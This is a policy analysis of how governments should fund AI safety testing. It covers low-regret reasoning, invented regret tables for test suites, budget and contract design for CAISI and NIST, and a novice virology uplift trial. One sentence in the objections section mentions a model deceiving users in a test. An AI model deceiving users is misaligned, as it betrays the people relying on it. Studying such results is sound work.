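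A funder therefore has to ask who else would do the work and whether they would act on it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* offers nine criteria for deciding who should build a test. For example, a developer may know its model best but has a conflict of interest in assessing it. There are still few alternatives to developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and a few government bodies.

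Public money may add more in areas that developers neglect. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compared 186 model release reports from developers with 248 outside sources. It found that developers' reporting on social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact was sparse, often superficial, and declining in some areas. A government test of one of these effects is less likely to duplicate what developers have already published, though it still needs to inform a decision.

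The value of public funding also changes as others start paying for the same work. The donor organisation Founders Pledge reports a $63,000 grant for a public dashboard of evaluation results. The grant went to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers whose standard format for such results CAISI has adopted. A government that funded the same dashboard would add little. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the law, including its duty to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Public money for the same checks would mostly save developers an expense, but the law doesn't require the auditor to build new tests of what models can do.

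## Testing the claim that evaluation spending pays off under every forecast

The value of testing depends on how dangerous AI becomes and how quickly it improves, and forecasters disagree about both. Some supporters of publicly funded testing argue that a government doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because the money will be well spent whoever is right. Policy analysts call a measure "no-regret" if it is worth its cost in every scenario they consider. A "low-regret" measure costs slightly more than it is worth in some scenarios.

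### What supporters of the claim promise

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, August 2026) considers how the US should prepare for AI companies automating their own research. It sets five criteria for measures worth taking despite uncertainty about how much this would speed up AI and how dangerous it would be. A measure should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and it should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator whose powers someone is likely to misuse. It should also "impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits", even if the feared risks prove unlikely.

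The third item on their list is a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which IFP had calculated by pricing the centre's tasks. The budget easily passes the cost criterion, because $84 million is very little for the US government. But the criterion is worded with an "or", so a cheap measure can pass it without doing any good. Fist and colleagues also call $84 million a "minimum bar" and expect managing a response to automated research to take substantially more, so the cost may not stay low.

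The full report from the Institute for Progress makes a stronger case, arguing that a more capable government would understand and handle a variety of AI risks better even if nobody ever fully automates AI research. That is a reason to expect some benefit in every scenario, though the report doesn't put a dollar value on it.

It is less clear that CAISI meets the criterion about cautious companies, because testing is voluntary. A company that offers its model early takes on extra work and perhaps a delay, which a less careful competitor can avoid by refusing.

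Winter and Bullock (2026) argue for far more spending in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid strict AI rules for now and use reporting requirements, skilled staff and government testing to build the ability to regulate well later. Their argument has four premises: within ten years AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

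If all this is true, they argue, governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation. They would accept even a 95% chance that a measure is wasted, because the 5% chance that it works would justify the cost a thousand times over. For CAISI's $84 million a year to break even with a 5% chance of success, success would have to be worth 20 times as much, or about $1.7 billion a year. To justify the cost a thousand times over, it would have to be worth about $1.7 trillion a year. The first figure is plausible if testing prevents even one serious disaster, but the second is plausible only under something close to their premise about the Industrial Revolution.

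Winter and Bullock concede that their measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalled and transformative systems were clearly not coming, and that preparation may not be enough if dire risks are already appearing. They therefore claim that the spending is a good bet, not that it pays off under every forecast.

Some people who expect AI to change society slowly also support this kind of spending. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists "no regret" policies that it says would help whatever happens with AI. These include early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. But a policy that helps in every scenario can still cost more than it is worth in some of them.

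### A regret table

Suppose a government is planning its testing for the next three years. It can buy one suite of tests for $30 million and never replace it, pay $60 million for a standing programme that replaces tests as they expire, or spend nothing. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Assumption | Slow progress | Medium progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life of a suite | 5 years | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
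| Benefit of a year with working tests | $10 million | $40 million | $200 million |
| Part of the three years the one-off suite covers | all | half | one-sixth |
| Part of the three years the standing programme covers | all | all | 60% |

The standing programme covers only 60% of the time under fast progress because its staff can't always finish a new suite before the old one expires. Its benefit is 60% of three years at $200 million a year, or $360 million, which leaves $300 million after the $60 million cost. The one-off suite works for half a year, which is worth $100 million, and nets $70 million after costs.

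Regret is how much less an option yields in a scenario than the best option would have. Under fast progress, the one-off suite has a regret of $230 million because it yields that much less than the standing programme, which is the best option in that scenario. The next table gives the net results in millions of dollars.

| Option | Slow | Medium | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off suite | 0 | 30 | 70 | 230 |
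| Standing programme | −30 | 60 | 300 | 30 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The standing programme is low-regret, but not no-regret. It loses $30 million if progress is slow, and that is the most it can lose compared with the best choice.

The one-off suite at least breaks even in every scenario, so it only just meets the definition of a no-regret policy, but its largest regret is almost eight times the standing programme's. A finance ministry that insists on no-regret spending would buy the suite and miss most of the benefit in the scenario where testing matters most.

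The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It doesn't need probabilities, which is an advantage here. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for putting probabilities on AI risk, because it has no record of similar events, as car accidents do, and no precise model, as poker does. They say that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. But they are nearly as doubtful about estimates of consequences, which the table depends on.

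A weakness of the rule is that it gives an unlikely scenario as much weight as a likely one. If the planner uses probabilities and thinks medium and fast progress are equally likely, the standing programme has the higher expected value unless the chance of slow progress is above about 81%. If that chance were 90%, the one-off suite would have an expected value of $5 million and the standing programme an expected loss of $9 million.

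### Why speed works in both directions

Faster AI progress makes test results more urgent but shortens the time the tests stay useful. In the example, a year of working tests is worth 20 times as much under fast progress as under slow progress, but a suite lasts only a tenth as long. Over its life, one suite is therefore worth $50 million under slow progress, $60 million under medium progress and $100 million under fast progress.

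This is why the one-off suite looks so safe. Under fast progress, though, the suite works for six months, and the government then goes two and a half years without working tests, when they would be worth $200 million a year. A buyer who looks only at the suite's own results would miss this gap and might conclude that the speed of AI hardly matters.

The same figures set a ceiling on what a government should pay for a replacement. If a suite lasts six months and a year of testing is worth $200 million, a replacement is worth buying at any price below $100 million. If a year of testing were worth only $40 million, the ceiling would be $20 million, and a $30 million suite would be a bad purchase. Rapid saturation therefore justifies spending more on tests only if the decisions that depend on the results also become more important.

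Winter and Bullock give an example of a law that could have gone out of date just as quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock conclude that a law should let an agency update such definitions. There is a similar argument for funding people who can write new tests rather than one fixed set of tests.

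### Which assumptions reverse the ranking

The table below changes one assumption at a time and shows where the standing programme stops having the smallest largest regret.

| Assumption | Original value | Standing programme loses its lead at |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the standing programme over three years | $60 million | $160 million |
| Part of the fast scenario it covers | 60% | 27% |
| Yearly benefit of testing under fast progress | $200 million | $46 million |
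| Life of the one-off suite under fast progress | 6 months | 18 months |
| Share of the assumed benefits that materialise in every scenario | 100% | 31% |

Most of these assumptions can be badly wrong without changing the answer. For example, the original cost estimate is probably too low for the fast scenario. Covering 60% of three years with suites that last six months takes 3.6 suites, which would cost $108 million if each replacement cost as much as the first. The programme would still net about $250 million.

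The last row is more worrying, because the benefits depend on someone acting on the results. If officials ignore so many results that less than about 30% of the benefits appear, spending nothing is the best choice under the minimax regret rule. At 25%, for example, the standing programme nets only $30 million under fast progress and loses more than $50 million under slow progress.

Fist and colleagues seem aware of this problem. They write that CAISI's autonomy and way of working matter more than its size, and they want it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. There was little sign that CAISI's tests influenced the decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, so a larger budget alone might produce better test results that officials still don't use.

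The benefit under slow progress determines whether the standing programme is no-regret, though it doesn't affect the ranking. If a year of working tests were worth $20 million in that scenario instead of $10 million, the programme would break even. Its regret would still be $30 million, because a one-off suite would provide the same benefit for half the price. A supporter who wants to call the programme no-regret therefore needs to show that its tests would be worth $20 million a year in a world with little danger, where they might, for example, help agencies choose products.

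A government could also wait to see how fast AI improves. Suppose it already has a working team, as the US does, but closes it for a year and reopens it if progress isn't slow. If rebuilding takes another year, the government will have tests only in the third year. Under fast progress, it will net $80 million, $220 million less than if it had kept the team. If it could reopen the team immediately, it would net $200 million and the regret would fall to $100 million.

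Waiting therefore does much less harm if a government can rebuild quickly, so Winter and Bullock's premise about slow institutions is very important. They say it takes years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and write suitable legal powers. CAISI and Scale AI took 20 months to produce a benchmark after announcing their partnership, which gives the premise some support.

### What recent forecasts got wrong

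AI forecasts are an obvious source for a planner estimating the useful lives in the first table. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened. Most forecasters underestimated progress, especially superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

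| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
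| GDP and employment | No large effects by now (most forecasters) | No large effects |

In August 2025, Todd expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. An agency that used this forecast to plan a test of similar difficulty might have expected the test to last five years. If it had lasted one year, its yearly cost would have been almost five times what the agency expected. Todd expected faster progress on the two benchmarks than most forecasters did, so planners who relied on the slower forecasts would have made even larger errors.

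Todd gives two reasons for these errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd wasn't sure this would last, so many of the forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also didn't fully appreciate that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The second mistake matters a lot for estimating useful lives. Suppose the best score on a new test rises from 2% to 4% in four months. At half a point a month, it would take more than 12 years to reach 80%. If the score instead keeps doubling every four months, it will take about 17 months. Scores usually slow down near the ceiling, so 17 months is probably too short, but 12 years is much further from the truth. Extrapolating in points per month is especially risky when the pilot scores are very low.

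Todd's results don't show that forecasters will keep making the same mistake. Many of the errors probably share a cause, the faster trend since 2024, so they are weaker evidence than the number of missed forecasts suggests. Todd's own forecasts became more accurate after accounting for that trend. Todd also reports that company leaders' predictions for the next six months mostly came true in six to 18 months. If developers tell an agency that models will beat its test in six months, the agency could plan for the test to stay useful for six to 18 months.

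### Fast progress with slow effects

The regret table assumes that tests wear out fastest when the benefits of testing are highest, but this may be wrong. Todd found that forecasters underestimated AI's abilities but were about right on GDP and employment. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) similarly predicts that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, while the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the effects on society.

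In such a world, tests might last only six months while a year of testing is worth much less than $200 million. If it is worth $40 million, the standing programme nets $12 million and the one-off suite loses $10 million. If it is worth only $10 million, the standing programme loses $42 million and the suite loses $25 million. This $10 million scenario is worse for both kinds of testing than any in the original table, and the one-off suite is no longer no-regret. Adding the scenario to the table would raise the standing programme's largest regret to $42 million, but that would still be smaller than the largest regret of any other option.

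The danger from AI can grow quickly even if its economic effects are slow. Companies have to redesign jobs and products before AI makes them much more productive, but attackers can benefit without such changes. Kapoor and Narayanan make this point themselves in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A planner should therefore not use GDP to estimate what a hacking test is worth.

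In the same essay, they offer qualified support for voluntary testing before release because it could give defenders more time. They expect it to add a few months at most, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, a government could pay experts to find security holes in hospitals, schools and power grids.

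Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. But they still plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat these tests with better models and tools, so they will have renewal and running costs too.

The regret table leaves out the resilience spending they prefer, because it compares testing only with less testing and with nothing. Suppose the government could spend the same $60 million on protecting hospitals and power grids, for a net gain of $40 million under slow progress, $60 million under medium progress and $250 million under fast progress. The largest regret of this option would be $50 million. The standing programme's largest regret would rise from $30 million to $70 million, because under slow progress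 it would lose $30 million while the protection gained $40 million. The programme would no longer be the best choice under the minimax regret rule.

These figures, like the others, are invented, but a treasury has to make this comparison. In practice the two kinds of spending may help each other, since a test can show which defences are urgent, and a warning is worth more when someone can act on it.

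### Objections

One objection to Winter and Bullock's argument is that it would justify nearly anything. If a 5% chance of helping is enough to justify one testing agency, it could also justify a second to check the first and a third in case both are wrong, and the argument gives a government no reason to stop there. Some of their reasoning limits this, because they count harm to innovation as a real downside and want only realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. But a measure can meet those conditions and still add very little to what the government already has.

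The detection model by Bova and colleagues shows how quickly the returns can fall. Doubling the sensitivity of weak tests cuts the chance of missing an AI system five steps past the danger threshold from 8% to 0.7%, and doubling it again lowers that chance by less than one more percentage point. If sensitivity is proportional to spending, the second doubling costs twice as much as the first and prevents less than a tenth as many misses. So even a government that accepts all of Winter and Bullock's premises should ask what the next $84 million would add.

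A budget can also understate the cost of hiring people with scarce skills. Winter and Bullock want governments to employ more top AI experts than they currently need, as a reserve for emergencies. Hiring those experts could take them away from other work. Fist and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people in the world work on ways to verify that countries are keeping an AI agreement, and they want CAISI to help lead that work too. Someone who moves from verification to testing can't be replaced quickly, even with more money.

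If half of the standing programme's $60 million pays for staff at $350,000 a year each, it employs about 29 people for three years. The programme would no longer rank first in the regret table if its true cost were $100 million higher, which would happen if each of these people could otherwise have produced about $1.2 million a year of public benefit beyond their pay. This is a lot for an average employee, but perhaps not for one of 50 experts in a neglected field. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, which would take fewer people away from other work.

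Expired tests can also do harm, because officials may keep citing old results as proof that AI is safe. Under fast progress, the one-off suite stops working with two and a half years remaining. If false reassurance causes $28 million of damage a year over that time, it cancels the suite's $70 million gain. The standing programme has the same problem for the 1.2 years it doesn't cover, but at that rate it would lose only about $34 million of its $300 million. This is therefore mainly a reason not to buy tests and then abandon them. A tester can reduce the danger by dating each result and withdrawing it when newer models make it misleading.

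More testing could also lead to bad regulation. A government with a large testing staff may find dangers because it is looking for them, and restrict harmless products. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that testing doesn't itself give officials power to restrict anything. That is reasonable for CAISI, but another part of the government could still act on CAISI's results. In the regret table, the standing programme would lose its lead if it caused an unnecessary restriction that cost $200 million under slow progress. Delaying a popular product could easily cost that much, so the low-regret claim depends on how cautiously the government acts on alarming results.

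Political support for testing may not last long enough for a standing programme to pay off. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, identifies several weaknesses in that support. The donors who fund testing organisations often also fund the groups that lobby for more testing, so opponents can accuse them of creating work for their friends. Frightening results also get the most attention, and can help a developer by making its model look powerful.

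People who already disagree about AI may also read the same result in opposite ways. If a model deceives its users in a test, a worried reader sees evidence of danger, while a sceptic points out that the tester set up the situation. Leicht thinks this makes it hard to agree on a score at which a government should act.

Leicht's most serious warning is about results that nobody acts on. If testers keep reporting alarming abilities and companies release the models anyway, officials get used to ignoring the reports. When those models do no visible harm, critics can say the testers were wrong before and discount the next warning, even if it is correct. Leicht therefore thinks more testing could make things worse. In the regret table, this would reduce the share of benefits that materialise, which is the assumption that can make spending nothing the best choice.

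Governments show some signs of responding. The NCSC reacted to UK AISI's Zero Energy result the same day, but it did so by advising potential victims, which is easier than ordering a company to delay a product.

Leicht suggests that testers, or a neutral body that combines their results, should end with a recommendation, ranging from releasing the model freely to not releasing it at all. They should also say whether a result is about the present model or where the technology is heading. Then a warning about future models wouldn't look like a false alarm just because the present one did no harm. Leicht would also separate the organisations that run tests from those that argue for requiring them, so that a government deciding whether to renew a testing budget doesn't have to rely on advice from people whose jobs depend on that budget.

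## Matching the form of funding to what lasts

A government that decides to keep testing AI also has to choose what kind of funding to use. The hypothetical agency spends $14 million a year on its 40 staff and $4 million a year on running tests. Its $10 million suite consists, as before, of $6 million of tasks and human baselines that last 18 months and $4 million of environments and software that last five years. Ignoring interest, the agency needs $4 million a year to replace the tasks and baselines and $800,000 a year to replace the environments and software.

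### Renewals, upkeep and salaries

The agency should pay for new tasks from a renewal line, a sum in each year's budget that it can spend only on replacing or extending tests. It then doesn't have to apply for a new grant every time a test expires. But staff with money for replacements will find tests to replace, even if nobody was using the old results. If AI progress slows, the money also arrives before the agency needs it. A finance ministry can limit both problems by releasing the money only when a test meets a retirement rule written in advance, and by letting the agency carry unspent money into the next year.

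Software and stored records suit project funding, with one payment to build them and a smaller yearly payment for upkeep. The ministry should approve both payments together. But upkeep costs can grow until little money is left for anything new. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, puts operation and maintenance at about 80% of federal spending on information technology, and many of the systems are obsolete. The agency should check every few years whether anyone still uses its software, and shut it down if nobody does.

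Staff and access agreements need multi-year commitments. An expert is less likely to leave a company for a job that may disappear in the next budget, and a company has less reason to build a relationship with testers who may soon be gone. Britain's 2025 Spending Review set departments' day-to-day budgets for three years and their capital budgets for four. In the US, Congress can give an agency more than a year to spend part of its annual funding. A November draft of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026) would give the International Trade Administration $590 million, with $102 million of it available until September 2028.

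Long funding commitments make it harder for a legislature to stop a bad programme, and any cuts fall on whatever isn't protected. The hypothetical agency spends $22 million a year on staff, running costs and new tasks. If the government cuts that by 10% and the agency can't reduce staff or running costs, its budget for new tasks falls from $4 million to $1.8 million. It can afford new tasks only every 40 months, and since they last 18 months, it has useful tasks less than half the time. Guaranteeing the jobs of a core team, instead of all 40 people, would let the agency take part of the cut from staff.

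### What counts as capital

Britain sets separate limits on capital and day-to-day spending, so whether a department can afford something can depend on how the cost is classified. Since 2016 departments have counted research and development as capital, and this can include researchers' pay. The international definition of research covers work that is new and has an uncertain outcome, but excludes routine testing. Designing a new kind of hacking test would therefore probably count as capital, while running it on the twentieth model would be day-to-day spending, even if the same person did both. A department with plenty of capital and little day-to-day money could build tests it can't afford to run.

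In national accounts, research, software and databases count as fixed assets if they are used for more than a year. Under the 2008 edition of the international rules, the value of a database includes the cost of organising the data but not the cost of producing them. The 2025 edition, which countries are still adopting, also counts the data as an asset. That would suit an archive of run records, since most of its cost comes from running the tests.

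Statisticians also have to assume how long these assets last. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis uses three years for packaged software and five for custom software, which is close to how long test software seems to last. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, recommends ten years for research if a country has no better evidence. That figure is an average for all kinds of research and would be far too long for test tasks. If the agency spread its $6 million of tasks over ten years, its accounts would show a cost of $600,000 a year instead of $4 million.

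### One-off money for a recurring need

CAISI's $10 million loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 mainly to replace ageing government computer systems. When NIST received the loan in 2024, its director, Laurie Locascio, said the money would build the new institute's foundation, according to MeriTalk. FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute upgrades to nuclear emergency response* quotes Haley Stevens, a Democratic member of Congress, who called the money a "one-time grant" and said that AI safety needed consistent appropriations. Stevens had joined a request for another $10 million in the previous budget, but Congress didn't provide it.

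Borrowing makes sense when a new system is cheaper to run than the old one, because the agency can repay the loan from the savings. GAO says borrowers normally have to start repaying within a year and finish within five. Suppose the hypothetical agency borrows $6 million for tasks that last 18 months and repays $1.2 million a year. When the tasks expire, it will have made one payment, still owe $4.8 million, and need another $6 million to replace them. If it keeps borrowing, its repayments will rise to about $4 million a year, which is what a renewal line would have cost from the start.

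The fund said that NIST's project was meant to save the federal government billions of dollars. That goal looks optimistic, since GAO put the expected savings from all the fund's projects at about $1.06 billion. Most of the savings would also go to other agencies that adopt AI, so NIST couldn't use them to repay the loan. From February 2024, new borrowers had to repay at least half of what they received unless officials granted an exception. Repaying half of CAISI's loan over five years would cost $1 million a year, a tenth of its regular funding.

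The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* lists about $6.2 million of the loan as obligated, meaning NIST has legally committed it. If that figure is current, about $3.8 million is left, which would last only about nine months at the $5 million a year that the loan had added to CAISI's budget.

CAISI can't count on another loan either. The fund's legal authority lapsed in December 2025, which froze nearly $200 million, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Congressional Spending Deal Could Revive Technology Modernization Fund*. Congress revived the authority until the end of September 2026. A stopgap law then extended it to 11 December (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

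Annual appropriations are better suited to renewal, but they can arrive late. The same stopgap law holds most programmes at their 2026 level and bars agencies from starting projects that had no money that year. The administration requested $27 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2027, according to IFP, including $16 million to expand work such as rapid tests of new models. CAISI has to wait for a full-year law to get that increase. The stopgap covers the first ten weeks of the fiscal year, more than a third of the life of a test that stays useful for six months. An existing budget line for renewing tests would help, because replacing a test would then probably count as continuing an activity that was already funded.

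IFP also suggests using the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off investments or sudden needs. It would suit buying secure computers, converting old records to a common format, or rebuilding containment after an incident. IFP would also use it to cover gaps until appropriations catch up. That is riskier, because the agency has to dismiss the people it hired if appropriations don't catch up.

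The administration could instead move money within NIST, whose main research account is about $1.1 billion. IFP estimates that about 70% of that account is flexible. Replacing the loan's $5 million a year would take less than 1% of the flexible part, although some other NIST project would lose that money.

Companies could also pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal body that would collect fees from developers who opt in, use them to finance accredited auditors, and assign those auditors to companies. If it charged a fee per model, its income would rise with its workload, unlike a fixed appropriation. But companies could stop paying by opting out, so fees would suit running costs better than permanent salaries.

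### Contract terms that protect the buyer

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four arrangements: a government can build a test itself, work with a contractor, give a grant to outsiders, or leave the job to an AI company. When outsiders build the test with public money, the contract determines what the government still has after the test is no longer useful.

It should include a retirement rule stating the score or audit finding that ends the test's use for each purpose. The agency should decide when a test has met the rule, because the contractor may hope to sell a replacement. The rule can also apply to individual tasks. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer gave useful information, while some harder ones still distinguished between models. If an agency retired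 those benchmarks entirely, it would have to pay again for hard tasks it already owned.

The contract can also set a date and a price for refreshing the test. The contractor doesn't know how hard the new tasks will have to be and will charge for that risk, and the date may turn out to be too early or too late. The agency can instead pay for an option to buy a refresh at an agreed price at any time in the next two years, which lets it wait until a refresh is needed.

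The government should own the run records, including individual answers and settings. Otherwise a contractor that loses the next competition could keep the only evidence of how older models performed. The government need not publish the records, but owning them may make developers more reluctant to submit models, so the contract has to separate test records from the developer's own property. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, which covers another of the institute's AI testing programmes, does this. NIST records logs of the evaluation but deletes the provider's software and data within 60 days of the project's end. It may keep one copy, but only to prove that it followed the rules, so it couldn't use that copy to link an old test to a new one and would need to run any extra tests before the deadline.

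The agency should also pay for a small pilot before the full build, if the pilot is quick. Suppose a benchmark costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of being too easy to be useful. A $100,000 pilot would detect two-thirds of such failures, so it has a 20% chance of saving the $2 million, which is worth $400,000 on average. But if the benchmark is sound and would last 18 months, a two-month delay loses a ninth of its value, or about $220,000. Since that loss occurs in only 70% of cases, the pilot still leaves the agency about $140,000 ahead on average, after subtracting the pilot's cost. If the benchmark would last only six months, the same delay would leave the agency about $170,000 behind.

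### NIST's platform and DualChem

In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform where outside organisations contribute either test data or models. NIST keeps the data secret, runs the tests and publishes the scores. The first three tests use images from quantum devices, human genetics and public safety.

In AITE, NIST maintains the lasting parts, the platform and the scoring, while data providers supply the data that will expire. Each dataset has a version number. According to its *AITE Overview*, NIST will add harder tasks as models improve and update its summary reports at least once a year.

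NIST's plans for paying for those tasks are much less definite. Its road map for AITE (NIST, 2026) sets no score at which it will retire a task, no date for harder ones and no budget for them. The platform started with results from a single model. NIST wants it to grow to hundreds of tests, but the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

Volunteers could make it cheap for NIST to renew its tests. NIST's *FAQs* explain that an organisation that provides data gets careful measurements of top models on its own task without having to run the evaluation. Once it has those measurements, though, the organisation may have little reason to write a harder version of the task. NIST could ask each provider for a reserve of harder tasks when it joins. If nobody provides replacements, NIST will have to pay for new tests or be left with a working platform full of expired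 ones.

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published in October, has a different weakness. The company built it under a cooperative research and development agreement with CAISI. US law lets a government laboratory contribute staff, facilities and equipment to such an agreement, but not pay its partner. The government gets a cheap first test this way, but there is no obvious source of money for a second. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests repeatedly in any field the government cares about. The government would have to pay for them under a separate contract or hope that Scale AI kept covering its own costs.

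Some of the work on DualChem should outlast its 600 questions. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, explains that government experts helped decide its scope and question categories. A later version could reuse both. Scale AI also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it. The 32% is a human baseline that would remain useful if a later version kept some of the same questions.

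Sehwag's announcement doesn't mention a retirement rule, a plan to refresh the test, or who owns the run records. If Scale AI alone controls the questions and records, the government will struggle to hire another company to extend the test. The government should settle this now, while the test still works and Scale AI wants more government business.

### Controlled trials twice a year

In February 2026 METR published a proposal for combining cheap tests with slower, more realistic ones. Its author had helped run a trial with Active Site, a research group, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. AI seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on whether people completed all three core tasks. This surprised many experts, because OpenAI's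 o3 had already outperformed 94% of virologists on written questions about their own specialties.

Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, so a trial like it is too slow to run before every release. The proposal is to keep running benchmarks on every model and hold a trial about twice a year to check what the scores mean. Suppose a trial finds that a model scoring 60% on a benchmark gives novices no real help. The agency then has some reason to expect a similar result from a model that scores 62%, but little reason to expect it from one that scores 85%.

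The trial cost $1.9 million. The proposal puts two well-known biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and notes that models beat most such benchmarks within months. Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million, nearly as much as the hypothetical agency spends running all its other tests. Later trials should be quicker to set up, and adding another model costs little once the participants are there.

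According to the proposal, finding skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a study, is a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the first trial for more than a year. An agency that wants a trial every six months therefore needs a permanent team that can prepare the next one while the current one is running. Separate grants for each trial would make it hard to keep such a team together.

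Holding trials twice a year is also too slow for some releases. If a model comes out just after a trial has started, nearly six months will pass before the next one begins, and another two months before it ends. That may be acceptable if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can tighten the safeguards when the results arrive. It can't do this once people have downloaded the model, so the trial would have to come before release. But the June executive order invites companies to give the government at most 30 days' early access, about half the length of the trial. The proposal also doesn't apply if even a few months of misuse would be intolerable.

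A reassuring result can be wrong too. In the first trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although images might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. People with more practice or better tools may get more out of the same model. The proposal therefore recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

### A yearly checklist

A budget holder can judge a testing programme each year with five measures. The thresholds in the table are judgement calls.

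| Measure | How to work it out | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that still answer their question | List the tests in use at the start of the year and count those that haven't met their retirement rules | Fewer than two-thirds still work, or staff keep citing expired ones |
| Delay from model release to result | Take the median over all important models | The developer's next model comes out first |
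| Decisions changed | Ask officials to write down their plans before each test and compare them with what they did | Officials can't name a result that would change their plans |
| Renewal spending against plan | Compare spending on new tasks with the amount budgeted | Spending is far below plan while tests expire, or far above it two years in a row |
| Staff retained | Count how many of last year's staff remain, and how many people can run each important test | More than a quarter have left, or only one person can run a test |

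The list of tests has to stay fixed during the year, because otherwise an agency could improve its score by deleting expired tests. Low renewal spending can mean that tests are lasting longer than expected, so the budget holder should read it together with the share of tests that still work.

Changed decisions are the hardest of these to interpret. In the worked example of a danger test, the new test flagged 6.5% of models. An agency that tested ten models a year with it would flag none in about half of years, even if the test worked well. A year without a changed decision is therefore weak evidence against the programme. It is much more worrying if nobody agreed beforehand what to do after a flag.
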